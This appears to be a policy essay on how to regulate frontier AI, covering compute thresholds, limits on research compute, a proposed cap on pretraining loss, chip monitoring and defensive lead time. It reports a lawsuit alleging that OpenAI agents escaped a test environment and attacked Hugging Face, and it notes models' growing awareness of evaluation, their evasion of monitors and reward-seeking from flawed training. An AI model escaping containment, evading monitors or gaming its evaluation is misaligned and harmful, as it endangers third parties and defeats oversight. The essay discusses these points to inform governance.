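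A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As budgets grow, more developers cross it with models well behind the leaders. Epoch AI's central forecast is that 235 notable models will be above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. A regulator with enough staff to examine ten models closely would have to choose among hundreds, and many companies would file reports on models that are no longer unusual.

A regulator that wants to watch only the strongest few models needs a compute threshold that rises with the largest training runs. If it wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve.

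### The proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25

While making an argument about regulation, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家 reports that he said training compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expected, and that capabilities could improve faster still as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. A rule that relied only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold would therefore miss some capable models.

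McCandlish's example was an incident in July 2026. According to a lawsuit by California's attorney general, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for more than two days. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) summarises the case. McCandlish said the regulation did not cover this incident because it relied on the compute threshold.

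Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has led the opposition. In October he criticised a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would impose costs on smaller developers and could give better-funded companies an advantage. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

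Anthropic's disclosure, two days after that article, shows that a model can exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten and still be among the best. But Sacks has a point about cost. At October's rental price for H100 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million, which many startups can raise. Also, if a federal law counted compute as SB 53 does, a startup that added a little training to another company's open-weight model might have to count the original run's compute as its own.

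The charge of self-interest is harder to judge. McCandlish says the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between 10^25 and 10^26. The threshold may cover more of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic already has staff who write risk assessments, while a startup would have to hire them. The rule could therefore still help Anthropic against small competitors.

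Lawmakers can reduce this problem by also limiting the rules to companies above a minimum revenue or research budget, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties. The consequences of crossing the threshold matter too, because a startup could probably manage to file a short report, but not to wait six months for permission to release a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the company's draft would allow blocking only for models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

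Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 should stay narrow because the field still lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and the law's reports should give policymakers the information to write better rules later. This is a good reason to start with few companies, but a weaker one for leaving out capable models, since reports on those models would be among the most informative.

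### Other ways to decide what to regulate

Legislators could make the threshold fall automatically. If it fell sixfold a year from 10^26 FLOP, it would reach about 8 × 10^22 after four years. A training run of that size costs around $150,000 at October's price, so the rule would cover university groups and many small companies. Nobody knows the right rate, either. After four years, the threshold would be 16 times too low if the true rate were threefold a year, and about 50 times too high if it were 16-fold.

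Capability tests avoid this problem because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. But by the time a model is ready for testing, its developer may already be using it internally, and someone could steal it. Results also depend on the scaffold and the budget, so a model that seems harmless in a weak scaffold can be dangerous in a better one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. He also says he does not know what the next major capabilities will be, and that current tests may not look for them.

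Regulators could instead apply the rules to whole companies, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Such rules can cover internal use and experiments as well as finished models, and a company cannot escape them by splitting one large training run into several. But they miss small companies with efficient methods and developers that publish a strong model without earning much from it. SB 53 combines the gaps of both approaches, because even its rules for large companies apply only to those that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A company with $50 billion in revenue that kept every run below that level would have no duties under the law.

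It seems best to combine these tests. A regulator can set a low compute threshold above which developers must notify it and test their models, at modest cost, and can use the results to decide which models need stricter rules. It also needs the power to apply the rules to a model below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

### Limits on research compute

None of these rules would do much to slow research itself, but a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of a developer's compute that can go to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that help with the work. It would also require a waiting period after each new model, during which the developer could sell access to the model but not use it to automate frontier research.

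The limit would begin in April 2027 for developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the waiting period. Mowshowitz endorses the bill in *RTFB* (2026), though he says he would not have a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply such a bill badly or too aggressively.

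Greenblatt's formula for research output gives a rough estimate that algorithmic progress would slow to about 73% of its old speed if a developer had to cut its research share from 60% of its chips to 30% and its researchers worked as fast as before. Progress would slow further if fewer agents were helping with the research. But the limit applies to a share, so a company could restore its research compute in full by doubling its chips. Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year, and at that rate doubling would take six months.

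In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill, and they have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they find serious gaps in it. Their biggest concern is that neither the limit nor the waiting period covers models below 10^25 FLOP. They think methods probably improve fast enough that a new model just under that threshold could outperform the older, larger models allowed after a waiting period of several months.

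Whether that is right depends on the rate of progress. With a six-month waiting period and sixfold yearly progress, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match a six-month-old model trained with 2.4 × 10^25, but not one trained with 10^26. At MIRI's 60-fold rate for followers, it would come close to matching the 10^26 model too. Anthropic's disclosure that many of its models took much less than 10^26 makes the concern more serious, because the older models may not be very large.

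Enforcement would also be slow. Independent checks of how developers divide their compute would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the limit. Until then, as Lifland and colleagues point out, developers could count compute in whichever way makes their research share look smallest. They could also let startups use their newest models for research and then benefit from the results.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

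In November 2026, Pachocki proposed limiting the result of pretraining instead of the compute. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

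Unlike with a compute threshold, developers can't get around the proposed limit on loss by training more efficiently, because loss falls whether they use more chips, better methods or better data.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. Developers who want to set their first limit before this range have very little time to agree on it.

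凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the idea but raised three objections. The first is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

He also thinks developers could cheat, with almost no downside, by changing training in ways that make the loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur in the test text. Auditors would notice this trick, and could train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. A subtler change, such as training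 the model to predict several tokens at once, would be harder to judge, because the developer may have a good technical reason for it and the loss figure may still be misleading.

Kaplan's last objection is that developers who cannot improve pretraining any further will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a model can learn from flawed training environments to seek high scores in harmful ways. A limit intended to give safety researchers more time could then produce models that are harder to control.

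Ivanov quantifies the first objection. He concludes from his estimate for open-weight models that a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure whether this would hold under an actual limit. Developers would then have a much stronger reason to look for gains elsewhere, so the slowdown could be smaller.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Under a simple per-token limit, Anthropic would appear closer to the limit than OpenAI even if their models predicted text equally well. This is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and using shared test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third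 party could prepare.

Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests that outside evaluators embedded in the companies could help check the results, and that regulatory scrutiny might deter cheating. His proposal is more convincing than a limit on loss alone, though less simple than a single number. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as a start. They expect obvious cheating to come to light, and think developers could add rules for reinforcement learning later.

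### Why some proposals restrict research on methods

A limit on finished models leaves developers free to keep improving their methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of better methods that nobody has yet used in a large training run. If methods improve sixfold a year and developers stay under a limit for two years, the first run after the limit could have 36 times the effective compute of the last run before it, with the same number of chips. A spy or a departing employee could also take the methods to a developer that never accepted the limit.

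A fixed limit on training compute would not stop progress, because methods would keep improving. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and the efficiency of methods sixfold, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year under the limit, down from 24-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 56% of the old speed. To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall to a sixth of its previous level each year.

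For these reasons Larsen and colleagues also want to restrict research on pretraining methods. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. But research is much harder to inspect than training. A trial of 10^20 FLOP takes a single server with eight H100s about nine hours, and no inspector could find every such server. A trial of 10^24 FLOP takes 320 chips for three months, which is easier to detect. Limits on research compute would therefore work best against methods whose benefits appear only in large runs, and would do little to stop someone with a good idea that works on a small model.

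Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. Developers who move chips from research to other uses can move them back, and a waiting period leaves them with strong models they have not yet used for research. A limit that creates an overhang is harmful only if the later burst of progress reduces safety more than the earlier delay improved it. A delay that researchers use to develop better monitoring can be worthwhile even if AI development later catches up completely.

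### What export controls can still delay

Rules for American developers would also give foreign competitors a chance to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes that developers admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry control the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

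Chip restrictions delay developers less when methods improve quickly. Suppose restrictions halve the compute that a country's developers can use for their largest training run. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the restrictions delay those developers by about five months. If it falls 60-fold a year, the delay is about two months.

Export controls also affect what a country can do after training an agent. With half as many chips, it can run half as many copies of the agent, and its developers can run half as many experiments. Better training methods do not remove these disadvantages if competitors use the same methods on more chips. Even if controls could no longer keep a country from training a capable agent, they could limit how many copies it runs for purposes such as research or cyberattacks.

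### Agreements that depend on monitoring chips

Countries could agree to limit AI development and check compliance by monitoring chips. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, relies on this. As backslashN describes it, developers would publish their algorithmic advances, which would be safe because governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to use them dangerously. AI development would have to go fast enough to stay ahead of what someone could do with unmonitored chips.

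Anthropic's disclosure started a dispute about whether that condition still holds. backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements based on checking compute and suggested that unmonitored chips may already be enough, or soon will be. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, they draw around 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts over the same period, or about 1,100 chips if the developer takes nine months. That many chips would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre.

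Vladimir Nesov replied that the outcome depends on how much compute the most dangerous models need, which Anthropic did not disclose. In his example, Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If newer methods cut the compute needed to about a third, a secret project would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Monitoring could catch a project of that size.

Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, accepts that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed and concludes that a pause could not last as long. The plan's rules also make a long pause harder to maintain, because a secret project could use every method published under them. If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, or about 900 H100s running for three months. Governments could keep methods secret instead, but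 then inspectors and safety researchers would know less about what each developer was doing.

The disclosure therefore weakens plans that depend on monitoring only very large data centres. Chip monitoring still has some use, because a project with 3,200 hidden chips would have few left over for experiments or for running agents, and would probably advance more slowly than a project with a hundred times as many. To rely on an agreement, governments would need to estimate how many chips could escape monitoring and, as methods improved, either shorten the planned pause or monitor smaller groups of chips.

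### Using the months before a capability spreads

Even if followers eventually match every capability, defenders can use the months before they do. On cyber tasks, open-weight models have usually taken four to seven months to match the best closed ones.

How much time defenders have to prepare also depends on when they get access. Suppose a developer gives hospitals, power companies and software maintainers a new model two months before public release, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months after the release. The defenders have six months, rather than the four they would have if the developer told no one until the release. A regulator can lengthen this period without slowing AI development by requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities when they find them and to help the organisations most at risk.

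A few months is enough to repair many software weaknesses, but rarely enough to replace old industrial equipment or develop and distribute a vaccine. Governments would have to start on these slower defences based on forecasts, before any model has the dangerous ability. They could fund defences that work against many threats, such as faster vaccine production and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

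Slowing the leaders can shorten the warning period if followers don't slow down too. If a leader four months ahead halves its speed and its follower continues at the leader's old speed, the follower catches up in eight months. The follower may slow down too, since it has fewer new models to copy, but defenders cannot count on that.

Most opportunities to prevent misuse end once a developer publishes a model's parameters. The developer of a closed model can suspend a suspicious customer, add a safeguard for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has their own copy, and can remove its safeguards with further training and run it in private. A government can order websites and hosting companies to take the model down, which makes it harder to find, but it cannot delete the copies on private machines. Testing for dangerous abilities therefore has to happen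 before publication, because a developer that discovers a problem afterwards can warn defenders but cannot take the model back.
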